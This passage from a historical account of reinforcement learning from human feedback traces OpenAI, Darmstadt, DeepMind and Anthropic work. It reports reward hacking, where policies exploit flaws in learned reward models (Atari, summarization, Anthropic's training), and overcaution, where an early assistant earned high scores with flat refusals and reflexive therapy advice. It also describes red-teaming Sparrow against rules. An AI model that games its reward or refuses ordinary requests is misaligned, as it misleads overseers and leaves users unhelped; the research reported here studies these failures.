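The researchers judged the accuracy themselves. Copying helped accuracy because a sentence taken from an article is usually true, while models that reworded the text often mixed up names or combined facts wrongly. The model also copied selectively. On Reddit, its summary began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with an empty word such as "hi" or "okay".

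OpenAI offered two explanations for the copying. The first was that the instructions told workers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, which was the easiest way for the model to be accurate. But that does not explain why workers preferred copied sentences to good human summaries, which the researchers thought better. The second was that workers wanted to finish quickly, and checking whether a summary is a copy is much faster than checking whether it is right. The reward model learned the workers' preferences, which differed somewhat from OpenAI's. When workers and researchers judged the same summaries, they picked the same one of four only about 40% of the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

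The team blamed part of this on the way it collected the data. Like Christiano's group in 2017, it collected new judgements while the policy trained. It retrained the reward model 19 times during that process. Answers had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time to check them. By the time the team identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

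A programming error showed another danger of this setup. One night a code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing only the reward would have produced gibberish, but because the penalty was reversed too, the model kept writing fluent English as it was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. Workers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, and the workers kept rating it while the researchers slept.

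### How far the two papers were independent

| | Böhm and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | ROUGE rewards summaries that people dislike | Safety methods need to work in language |
| Human data | Published ratings of 2,500 summaries | 5,000 choices for each style, 60,000 for each summarization task |
| Loss | Bradley–Terry, on pairs made from ratings | The same formula with four options |
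| Reward model | A small network on top of BERT, which stayed unchanged | GPT-2, fine-tuned |
| What reinforcement learning trained | A sentence selector | The whole language model |
| Restraint on the policy | It could only select sentences | KL penalty |
| Result | People preferred the summaries to those trained on ROUGE | Good control of style, but summaries that were mostly copies |

Neither group could have taken its method from the other's September paper. The Darmstadt paper came out first, and the fifteen days before OpenAI's paper were far too short for OpenAI to collect its data. Böhm and colleagues presented the Darmstadt paper at a conference in Hong Kong that November, and Ziegler's group at OpenAI had already listed it as a conference paper. OpenAI knew the Darmstadt group's earlier work, because it cited Gao's papers of June and July 2019, but its own team had been working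 since 2018.

The 2017 paper is directly connected to OpenAI's summarization paper, since Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown were authors of both. Böhm's paper does not cite it, but three of the six authors, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, certainly knew it. They had cited it in APRIL as an example of learning from preferences in Atari games. In June 2019 they discussed it at more length and complained that its method failed at some robotics tasks even after 5,000 comparisons, although Christiano's group had used about that many only for Atari. The July paper cites a 2018 follow-up by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind as a sign of growing interest in learned rewards, which it describes as "largely overlooked" in text generation.

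So the Darmstadt group knew of the safety researchers' work and may have taken some encouragement from it, but it is much harder to find anything the group needed from them. Peyrard and Gurevych had already learned a score from human judgements and optimized it, and Gurevych had co-written a paper on reinforcement learning for summarization in 2015. The group had taken the idea of learning from pairs from Heidelberg. APRIL also thanks Johannes Fürnkranz and Christian Wirth, whose work on preferences in reinforcement learning began before OpenAI was founded. The complaint about ROUGE was widespread and gave summarization researchers their own reason to look for a better reward. The group would very probably have written much the same paper without the 2017 one.

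This makes the pair good evidence that the core idea, fitting a reward to human judgements of text and then optimizing it with reinforcement learning, would have reached summarization by about 2019 in any case. It is weaker evidence about the method later used to train chatbots. Böhm's group had a pretrained model that could process text, but none that could write a summary by itself. Its human ratings were a fixed set for other systems' summaries, and it could not collect ratings of the summaries its own program produced. OpenAI had a strong model and a supply of new judgements. Its summaries were arguably worse for a reader who wanted something other than copied sentences, but its method did not depend on the task, and the same code made text cheerful, descriptive or short.

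### What OpenAI changed in 2020

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, published a year after the first paper, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the Reddit posts again, with larger models and much better data. They called Böhm's and Ziegler's papers the work most directly related to theirs, and most of their changes addressed problems Ziegler's group had reported.

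They switched from collecting judgements continuously to sending workers large batches of pairs, which left time to check the answers. After each batch, they retrained the models on everything collected so far. They also gave the workers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On a sample of pairs, workers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because two people choosing at random between two summaries agree half the time, but the gap between workers and researchers had disappeared.

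The policy and the reward model both started from a version of GPT-3 already fine-tuned to summarize with supervised learning. The main 2019 models had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning became the standard pipeline.

The results were much clearer than before. The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to those of the Reddit writers 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised fine-tuning. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, but its summaries were also longer, and workers may have liked the extra detail. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. It also summarized news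 articles almost as well as a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on them, despite having no training on news summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also confirmed Böhm's complaint about ROUGE. When two summaries came from a supervised model, ROUGE agreed with the workers' choice about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, whose summaries were better, ROUGE agreed about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed 62% of the time.

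The learned reward had limits too. The team trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties. As the predicted reward rose, people at first liked the summaries more, but eventually they liked them less. Peyrard and Gurevych had seen the same thing with a linear score and a genetic algorithm. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

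The comparison with supervised fine-tuning was not quite fair, as the researchers acknowledged. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for free, while the feedback took thousands of hours of paid work under supervision. The team couldn't afford to have the same workers write an equally expensive set of good summaries, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better data and how much from reinforcement learning. Still, Christiano thought the result looked ready for use in products, and some of the team began to apply it to OpenAI's commercial models.

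### The Darmstadt work after 2019

Yang Gao, who had led most of the Darmstadt work on learned rewards, moved to Royal Holloway, University of London, in June 2019, before the paper with Böhm came out. The group wanted to continue by summarizing several articles at once and testing whether people could answer questions after reading only the summary. It also thought that rewards learned from human judgements could improve translation, text simplification and dialogue. It mentioned these wider uses in a sentence at the end of a paper on news summaries, whereas OpenAI had started its work because the idea was general.

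The groups also worked on very different scales. Gao's July 2019 system ran on a workstation with a four-core processor and no graphics cards, and needed about two seconds of training for each set of articles. Böhm's group left BERT unchanged partly because fine-tuning it on long articles would have taken too much computing power. The reinforcement learning alone for OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. A university group with a public research grant could have the idea in the same month as OpenAI, but it could hardly have run OpenAI's 2020 experiment. Repeating that experiment without OpenAI would have required a large language model and the money to pay people to judge its answers, and in 2019 few organizations outside the big technology companies had both.

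## DeepMind from reward modeling to Sparrow

Three DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper, and the company's safety team continued that work. The team's later projects are mainly useful for showing how quickly a well-funded laboratory that already knew the method would apply it to language models. OpenAI published its first paper on this application in September 2019, and DeepMind published its first in March 2022.

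### Demonstrations and preferences on Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) continued the 2017 experiments directly. Four of its authors worked at DeepMind and two, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, at OpenAI. They wanted to fix two weaknesses in the 2017 method. People can only compare clips of what the policy already does, so their feedback cannot lead it to parts of a game it never reaches. Each comparison also provides at most one bit of information, and a person makes only a few hundred an hour.

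The researchers therefore first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. An annotator then compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips per game, each clip about 1.7 seconds long, while the policy and the reward model kept training. OpenAI used the same order for summarization two years later, with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the policy to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and it became better than humans at Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player seldom scores by chance, preferences without demonstrations led to no progress. But in most of these experiments, a program judged the clips by the game's true score. Feedback from human contractors worked better than the program's in one game and clearly worse in three. The contractors favored clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring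 in some direction, and the policy then got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behavior because the learned reward encouraged it.

Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them. In three games the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score fell sharply, because the policies had found behavior that the frozen models scored too highly. The problem did not last when an annotator kept judging new clips and could mark this behavior as bad. Both of DeepMind's later language projects collected new judgements in repeated rounds.

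### Reward modeling as a research program

Also in November 2018, DeepMind's safety team proposed the method as a general approach to AI safety. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) addresses how to create agents that behave as their users intend. It proposes learning a reward from the user's feedback and then training a policy to maximize it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

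The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. For instance, known methods can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route.

People can't judge every task on their own, however. Leike and colleagues gave the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel, where a user would have to read the whole book to give a single judgement. They suggested first training assistants on narrower tasks, such as summarizing the plot or checking how the characters develop, and then letting the user judge the novel with the assistants' help. The novel-writing agent could in turn help judge something harder. They called this recursive reward modeling, and they did not know whether errors would grow from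 one step to the next. They also thought the approach's greatest weakness might be that policies exploit mistakes in the reward model.

Language played a small part in this program. Leike and colleagues cited the Kreutzer group's use of preferences in translation alongside the 2017 paper, but they expected to make progress with deep reinforcement learning agents in games and simulated environments. They treated natural language mainly as a convenient way for users to give instructions and feedback.

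### Two people change places

Irving had started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he left for DeepMind after the team's first paper, and Christiano then led the work on the second. That puts the move between September 2019 and September 2020. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he led OpenAI's Reflection Team and DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. According to LawZero's biography *Geoffrey Irving*, the DeepMind team worked on the safety of large language models and did broader work on advanced AI.

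Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021, after four years of work on RLHF and recursive reward modeling, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He took over the team that Christiano had just left. MATS, a research training program, says in its biography *Jan Leike* that he worked on the later OpenAI models InstructGPT and ChatGPT and developed the company's approach to alignment research.

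Irving brought DeepMind practical experience of training a language model on human judgements, including ways the training had gone wrong, and an interest in debate between AI systems. Leike brought OpenAI a plan for supervising systems that people cannot judge unaided. The plan fitted OpenAI's existing work, because Christiano's team had already begun to study tasks in which people need an AI system's help.

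DeepMind thus published its first project of this kind at least a year and a half after hiring someone who had led one. It most likely waited because it lacked a suitable model and the software to train it. Irving's team at OpenAI had also had to build much of its own infrastructure. DeepMind described Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model, in December 2021 and published the first RLHF project based on it three months later. The safety team's focus on agents probably also contributed to the delay. But if the main obstacle had been not knowing the method, DeepMind should have been among the first to use it on language.

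### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of Gopher trained to answer questions and back each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Language models can invent facts convincingly, and a person checking every claim independently will be slow and miss errors. A quotation makes the answer easier to judge. Irving was one of the project's two supervisors.

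None of the authors of the 2017 paper took part, but Menick and colleagues wrote that they followed its pipeline, with small changes:

1. They gave Gopher a few examples, and it wrote tens of thousands of answers with quotations from pages found through Google Search. Contractors picked out good ones, which supplied a first training set of about 5,000.
2. A short round of supervised fine-tuning taught Gopher the format.
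3. Raters compared two answers to the same question. They marked whether each was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better one. The researchers kept only raters whose choices matched their own on 85% of a test set. This produced 33,242 rated pairs.
4. A smaller version of Gopher, with 7 billion parameters, became the reward model. It learned to predict the choices and also whether an answer was both plausible and supported.
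5. Reinforcement learning trained the large model on this reward, with a KL penalty credited to Jaques's and Ziegler's work.

They repeated this cycle six times. They used an older algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), instead of PPO. A2C raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds an expected score, as Kreutzer's 2017 update for translation does.

GopherCite could also use the reward model more simply, by writing 16 or 64 answers and showing the user only the one with the highest score. The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

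| How GopherCite chose its answer | 115 short factual questions | 121 questions that need an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First answer after supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 36% |
| First answer after reinforcement learning | 61% | 46% |
| Best of many after supervised fine-tuning | 80% | 58% |
| Best of many after reinforcement learning | 75% | 67% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score for the model's first answer by about ten points, but choosing among many answers added more. On the short questions, the supervised model with this selection scored highest, although its lead was within the margin of error. Menick and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made the answers too similar for choosing among many to help. The learned reward clearly helped, but the need for reinforcement learning depended on whether a company could afford to generate dozens of answers to every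 question.

GopherCite could also use the score to decide when to decline a question. When it answered "I don't know" to the lowest-scoring third of questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% and 80% on the two question sets. But on the questions that needed explanations, raters preferred its answers to those of Reddit users only 43% of the time.

GopherCite's most serious limit is that a supported answer may still be false. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the slogan. Hardly any page denies that the drink makes people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has little to quote in support of the true answer.

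### Sparrow

Eight of GopherCite's eleven authors then worked with a larger group at DeepMind to build Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how the group started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and collected two kinds of feedback.

In the first, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several replies. In the second, they received one of 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make Sparrow break it, and then reported whether they had succeeded. Specific rules directed raters to problems they might not have thought of and made their judgements more consistent. Pairs of raters who checked the same conversations agreed more on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule about harm (Krippendorff's alpha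 of 0.53) than on whether it had said anything harmful in general (0.37).

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. The preference model scored replies to predict which one raters would choose. The researchers added a random reply from elsewhere in the data to every comparison, so that the model learned to give irrelevant replies low scores. The rule model took a conversation and one rule as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule. Because the rule was part of the input, one model could handle all the rules.

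For reinforcement learning, DeepMind again used A2C with a KL penalty. The reward was the sum of the two models' scores, adjusted to a common scale. Sparrow wrote the user's turns as well as its own, so each reply became part of the context for the next. Some conversations began with hostile questions from another language model. The researchers found that training on the preference score alone made people like the replies more but also made Sparrow break more rules.

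In use, Sparrow wrote eight replies, four of them based on search results, and showed the one with the highest combined score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r̄))) × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Here r is the preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and p_i is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. Suppose there are only two rules. A reply with a preference score 1 above average gets 0.73 for the first factor. If its probabilities of following the rules are 0.9 and 0.4, the second factor is 0.6 and the total is 0.44. A reply with an average preference score and a probability of 0.95 for each rule gets 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48, so it ranks higher.

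When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time, compared with 61% for Chinchilla when it was given a prompt and required to search. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training did not help with several rules, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being.

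The rules also covered only faults that a rater can see in a single conversation. After reinforcement learning, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 in a test of whether a model links occupations to gender stereotypes, where scores run from −1 to 1 and 0 is balanced. On deliberately ambiguous questions about social groups, it rose from 0.05 to 0.10, largely because the model had become less likely to answer "I don't know". Irving told Tom Reed of the podcast 80,000 Hours that Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements in factual answers, but that after some training on poetry it readily wrote racist poems.

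Safety was still the main motive. Glaese and colleagues wrote that they had chosen dialogue partly to gain experience for later AI systems that would discuss difficult cases with the people supervising them. They also took ideas from outside DeepMind and OpenAI, including Anthropic's division of good behavior into being helpful, honest and harmless. LaMDA's developers, elsewhere in Google, had also collected ratings for individual rules, but they did not use reinforcement learning. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, co-authored the Sparrow paper and advised the project, so by September 2022 the method had attention from well above the safety team.

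### Feedback for agents in a simulated house

A different DeepMind group trained agents on human feedback at about the same time. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes agents in a simulated house that carry out a player's instructions, such as putting a tissue roll on the bathtub, or answer questions. The group had already trained agents to imitate people and wanted to improve them, but nobody could write a reward for every request a person might make.

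Comparing two clips, as in the 2017 paper, was impractical because each five-minute session had different rooms, objects and requests. Raters therefore watched one recording and marked the moments at which the agent made progress or a mistake. Abramson and colleagues collected 5,104,000 marks and treated each as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same session:

P(later moment preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(later) − U(earlier))))

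U is the learned value of everything that has happened so far, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in U. If U rises from 0.2 to 1.2 when the agent picks up the right object, the agent earns 1 point. If U falls back to 0.2 when the agent drops the object, the agent loses that point, so it gains nothing by repeatedly picking the object up and dropping it.

The agent trained with both reinforcement learning and imitation completed 89% of people's requests, or 93% of the human success rate. It improved more at moving things than at answering questions. It trained on recordings of people's instructions, so it could not learn from a conversation in which the other player reacts.

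This group shared no authors with the two 2018 papers, with GopherCite or with Sparrow. It also had a different aim, which was to build capable agents, and its paper does not mention the control of advanced AI. But it was not independent of the 2017 work. Abramson and colleagues cited the 2017 paper, Ibarz's follow-up and OpenAI's summarization papers as examples of the approach. Two of the project's leaders, Greg Wayne and Timothy Lillicrap, had given detailed feedback on Leike's research program in 2018. So had Serkan Cabi, who led a 2019 DeepMind project on robots that learned from human judgements. These groups had practical reasons to want a learned reward and would probably have looked for one without the 2017 work, but they worked at the same lab as people who already had one.

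## OpenAI and Anthropic after the split of 2021

When Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021, several of the people behind OpenAI's work on human feedback were leaving. Christiano went to do theoretical research, and a larger group founded Anthropic. A year later the two companies published similar papers about five weeks apart. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022). Anthropic described a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022). Both teams fitted a reward model to comparisons and then used it to train a large language model with PPO. The papers were not independent discoveries, since both lists of authors include people who had worked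 together on human feedback at OpenAI.

### Who left and who stayed

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that seven people moved together from OpenAI to the new company at the beginning of 2021. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, said in the same interview that the group had worked together for years on subjects such as "the original RL from Human Preferences", meaning the 2017 paper. At OpenAI they had made what he called a focused bet that AI would advance largely through bigger models and that safety research should therefore work on those models. They wanted an organization that made all its decisions with this bet in mind.

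Later accounts describe the motive more generally. Fortune (2023) reported that Dario Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. Daniela Amodei said at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something". Founders have good reasons to describe a departure this way, but the skills this group already had matter more to the history of RLHF.

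| Researcher | 2017 paper | 2019 paper on GPT-2 | 2020 paper on summaries | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anthropic |
| Tom Brown | Yes | Yes | No | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alignment Research Center, but co-wrote the InstructGPT paper |
| Jan Leike | Yes | No | No | OpenAI |
| Jeff Wu | No | Yes | Yes | OpenAI |
| Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe | No | No | Yes | OpenAI |

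Each of the two 2022 papers therefore shared two authors with the 2017 paper. On the Anthropic paper, they were Amodei, who led the work on the reinforcement learning software, and Brown, who led the engineering, including the design and stability of the reinforcement learning systems. Ben Mann, whom the podcast transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* introduces as one of the architects of GPT-3, led the design of the interface for collecting feedback.

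The two teams also stayed in touch. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and had joined Anthropic by the time the paper came out. OpenAI's team thanked Mann and Jared Kaplan, who led Anthropic's project, for comments on its draft. Anthropic's team thanked Christiano, Leike and Wu for comments on its own.

### InstructGPT

According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Ryan Lowe ended up leading the effort to bring the 2020 summarization results into OpenAI's products, and that effort became a separate team. Lowe and Leike are the team leads on the InstructGPT paper, which describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team. So OpenAI's safety researchers were still the people who brought RLHF into its products.

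OpenAI's customers could already send prompts to GPT-3, but the model often treated an instruction as text to continue. In one example, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote about a frog.

Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so the team had its labelers write some. It trained an early InstructGPT on written answers alone, offered it to customers on a web page called the Playground, and used the prompts they typed there to train the next version. Nearly half of these prompts asked for new text, such as a story, and only 4% asked for a summary.

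About 40 contractors did the labeling. OpenAI found them through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and chose those who did well on a test of how they handled sensitive content. The training had three steps:

1. GPT-3 learned to imitate written answers to about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
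3. PPO trained the model from step 1 on 31,000 customer prompts, with a KL penalty.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine, so the 33,000 prompts supplied between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same answers so often that it overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example.

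The team also added something to the third step. Reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team therefore kept training it on ordinary text at the same time, so that it maximized

average penalized reward + γ × average of ln π(x)

where x is a passage from the pretraining data, π(x) is the probability that the policy gives it, and γ sets how much this second goal counts. This reversed most of the losses. A stronger KL penalty cost a good deal of reward and never fully repaired them.

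In the main result, which surprised many people, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the desired behavior. On tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

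Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the result does not simply reflect the training labelers' own habits. But it shows which answers people like, not that the small model knew more or reasoned better than one a hundred times its size. On a test of common misconceptions, the small model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The gain also combines the effects of steps 1 to 3, so it can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

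During training, labelers prioritized helping the user, even when a request was harmful, so InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to. It also went along with false premises. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

### When preferences beat imitation

Anthropic had no customers in 2021, and its first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), gave a different reason for building an assistant. The researchers argued that anyone who can work on a problem directly needs a good excuse not to, and that safety researchers had one only until large language models gave them general and highly capable AI systems to study. Anthropic's researchers proposed making such a model "helpful, honest, and harmless", and OpenAI's team adopted these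 three criteria for InstructGPT.

Anthropic's researchers started with the simplest method available, a prompt of 4,600 words containing 14 made-up conversations with an ideal assistant. It worked fairly well on large models. They then tested whether learning from preferences was worth the extra trouble compared with imitating good examples. They trained some models to imitate only the better item in each pair, and others to compare both items using the Bradley–Terry loss, for which they cited the 2017 paper. The models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how often each method identified the better item in new examples.

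Preference modeling did much better than imitation learning where quality comes in degrees, as in OpenAI's published comparisons of summaries, and its lead tended to grow with model size. Where an item is either right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests, the two methods did about equally well. Askell and colleagues found this fairly intuitive. A model that imitates items of mixed quality must either use only the best, which leaves little data, or copy a lot of mediocre work.

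These experiments tested whether a model could recognize good answers, not whether it could write them. The researchers expected that reinforcement learning would hardly teach a model to produce good answers if it could barely recognize them, so the large gains on ranked tasks were a reason to go on to RLHF.

The researchers also tried to reduce the number of human judgements they needed, because these are expensive. Before training a preference model on human comparisons, they trained it on public data that implied judgements of quality, such as the popularity of answers on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia edits that reversed vandalism. This helped large models considerably when only 500 or 5,000 human comparisons were available. Oddly, it helped more when the researchers reduced the public rankings to labels of "good" and "bad". They suspected that a model trained on one detailed ranking must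 unlearn it before learning another.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

To train its assistant, Anthropic hired people through Mechanical Turk and Upwork to talk with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn the model offered two replies and the person picked one. Bai and colleagues collected two separate datasets this way. For helpfulness, people asked for help with anything they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The reward model then learned to give that reply the lower score.

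| What produced the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to act as if it had read the long prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model choosing the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, since the safest reply to an awkward question is often useless. A reward model trained mainly on preference data for one goal did much worse than chance on data for the other. Training on a mixture of the two worked, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions.

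Early versions of Anthropic's assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to the way they had collected the data. Since people always continued with the more harmful reply, the conversations got worse, and the reward model was trained on few examples of a good answer to a harmful request, so a flat refusal was enough for a high score. The researchers would have preferred what they called a "hostage negotiator", which explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on more prompts from the helpfulness data.

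The reward model also became less reliable as the policy improved. To measure this, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's scores rose further and further above the second's, which meant the policy was exploiting mistakes in the reward model used to train it.

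To fix this, they retrained about once a week for about five weeks. Each time, they put their best models in front of the crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. Stiennon's group had worked in similar but slower batches for summaries. In a controlled test, they trained one model on 44,000 of the original comparisons and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources in the table. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, so the improvement came from better data, not just more data.

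The side effects of RLHF depended heavily on model size. Small models got worse at standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at nearly all of these tests when given no examples, and did about as well as before when given some. Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who worked only with small models could wrongly conclude that training on human feedback always makes models less capable. But size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's much larger model also lost ability until the team mixed ordinary text into its training. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense that both teams used, RLHF alone lowered OpenAI's results and raised Anthropic's, and neither paper explains the difference.

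Anthropic supervised its workers less closely than OpenAI did. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers selected them for how well they wrote and did not check the choices they made. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', they agreed only about 63% of the time. The workers seldom checked facts and often preferred replies with broken web links. The workers also preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers 56% of the time, but the researchers thought many of the writers' questions had been too easy.

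### Replication or rediscovery

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning on written answers | Training to act as if the model had read a long prompt |
| Where the prompts came from | Mostly customers | Crowdworkers, plus 369,000 that a language model wrote |
| What people judged | Rankings of four to nine answers | Two replies at each turn of a conversation |
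| Harmful requests | Helpfulness came first | A separate set of comparisons |
| Largest reward model | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Protection against lost skills | Ordinary text mixed into the training | None |
| New comparisons | Mostly on answers from supervised models | About weekly, on the latest RLHF models |

Most of these differences follow from the labs' circumstances. OpenAI had customers who typed instructions, while Anthropic had to create its own conversations. Because Anthropic had no product, it could devote a quarter of its comparisons to provoking its model. Both labs fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, then used PPO with a KL penalty, and both named Stiennon's summarization paper as the work they had followed.

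Two of Anthropic's choices make the common origin especially clear. Bai and colleagues used the reward model's score directly as the reward, though they wrote that there was "no good reason" to do this except that earlier work such as Stiennon's had. They also kept the KL penalty, but multiplied it by only 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected it might be unnecessary. A team that had developed the method independently would be unlikely to have included two steps it saw little reason for. DeepMind's use of A2C in the same months also shows that PPO was not the only workable algorithm.

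Christiano had argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic should not count as evidence for this because many of its staff were the same people. He seems clearly right. Anthropic's team knew the 2017 paper, included two of its authors, and was working on the same problem as OpenAI's alignment team, so it fails all three tests of independence.

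The two teams were exchanging ideas well before either paper came out. Askell worked on both projects, OpenAI's paper borrowed Anthropic's three criteria, and each team read the other's drafts. This weakens the case that they moved from summaries to a general assistant independently.

The similarity between Anthropic's results and InstructGPT's is good evidence that the method was reliable and easy to transfer. Anthropic used its own language models and software and different workers, and it got the same broad result little more than a year after it was founded. InstructGPT's success therefore did not depend on some peculiarity of GPT-3 or of OpenAI's contractors. Bai and colleagues also admitted that they had little experience of applying reinforcement learning to large language models, which suggests that other competent groups could have managed it too once they had decided to try, as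 Anthropic's founders had already done at OpenAI.

### Scaling language models for the sake of feedback

In a conversation between Anthropic's founders that the company published, Dario Amodei said that using human feedback on top of language models was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing ones were not smart enough for it. His account suggests that large pretrained models were tied to the work on human feedback, although they look like a part of the method that came from elsewhere because people built them to predict text. Amodei's website describes him as the co-inventor of RLHF and says that he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he worked on both parts of the later method.

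This could be hindsight from the head of a company that sells large models and presents itself as a safety company. But he said something similar in 2019, when he told a journalist that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about their values. The technical record also fits his account. Christiano's first prototype had failed with a small model in 2017, and Anthropic later found that RLHF helped large models most.

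Bai and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to think that the starting model matters a great deal. For much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

gain in reward ≈ k × √KL

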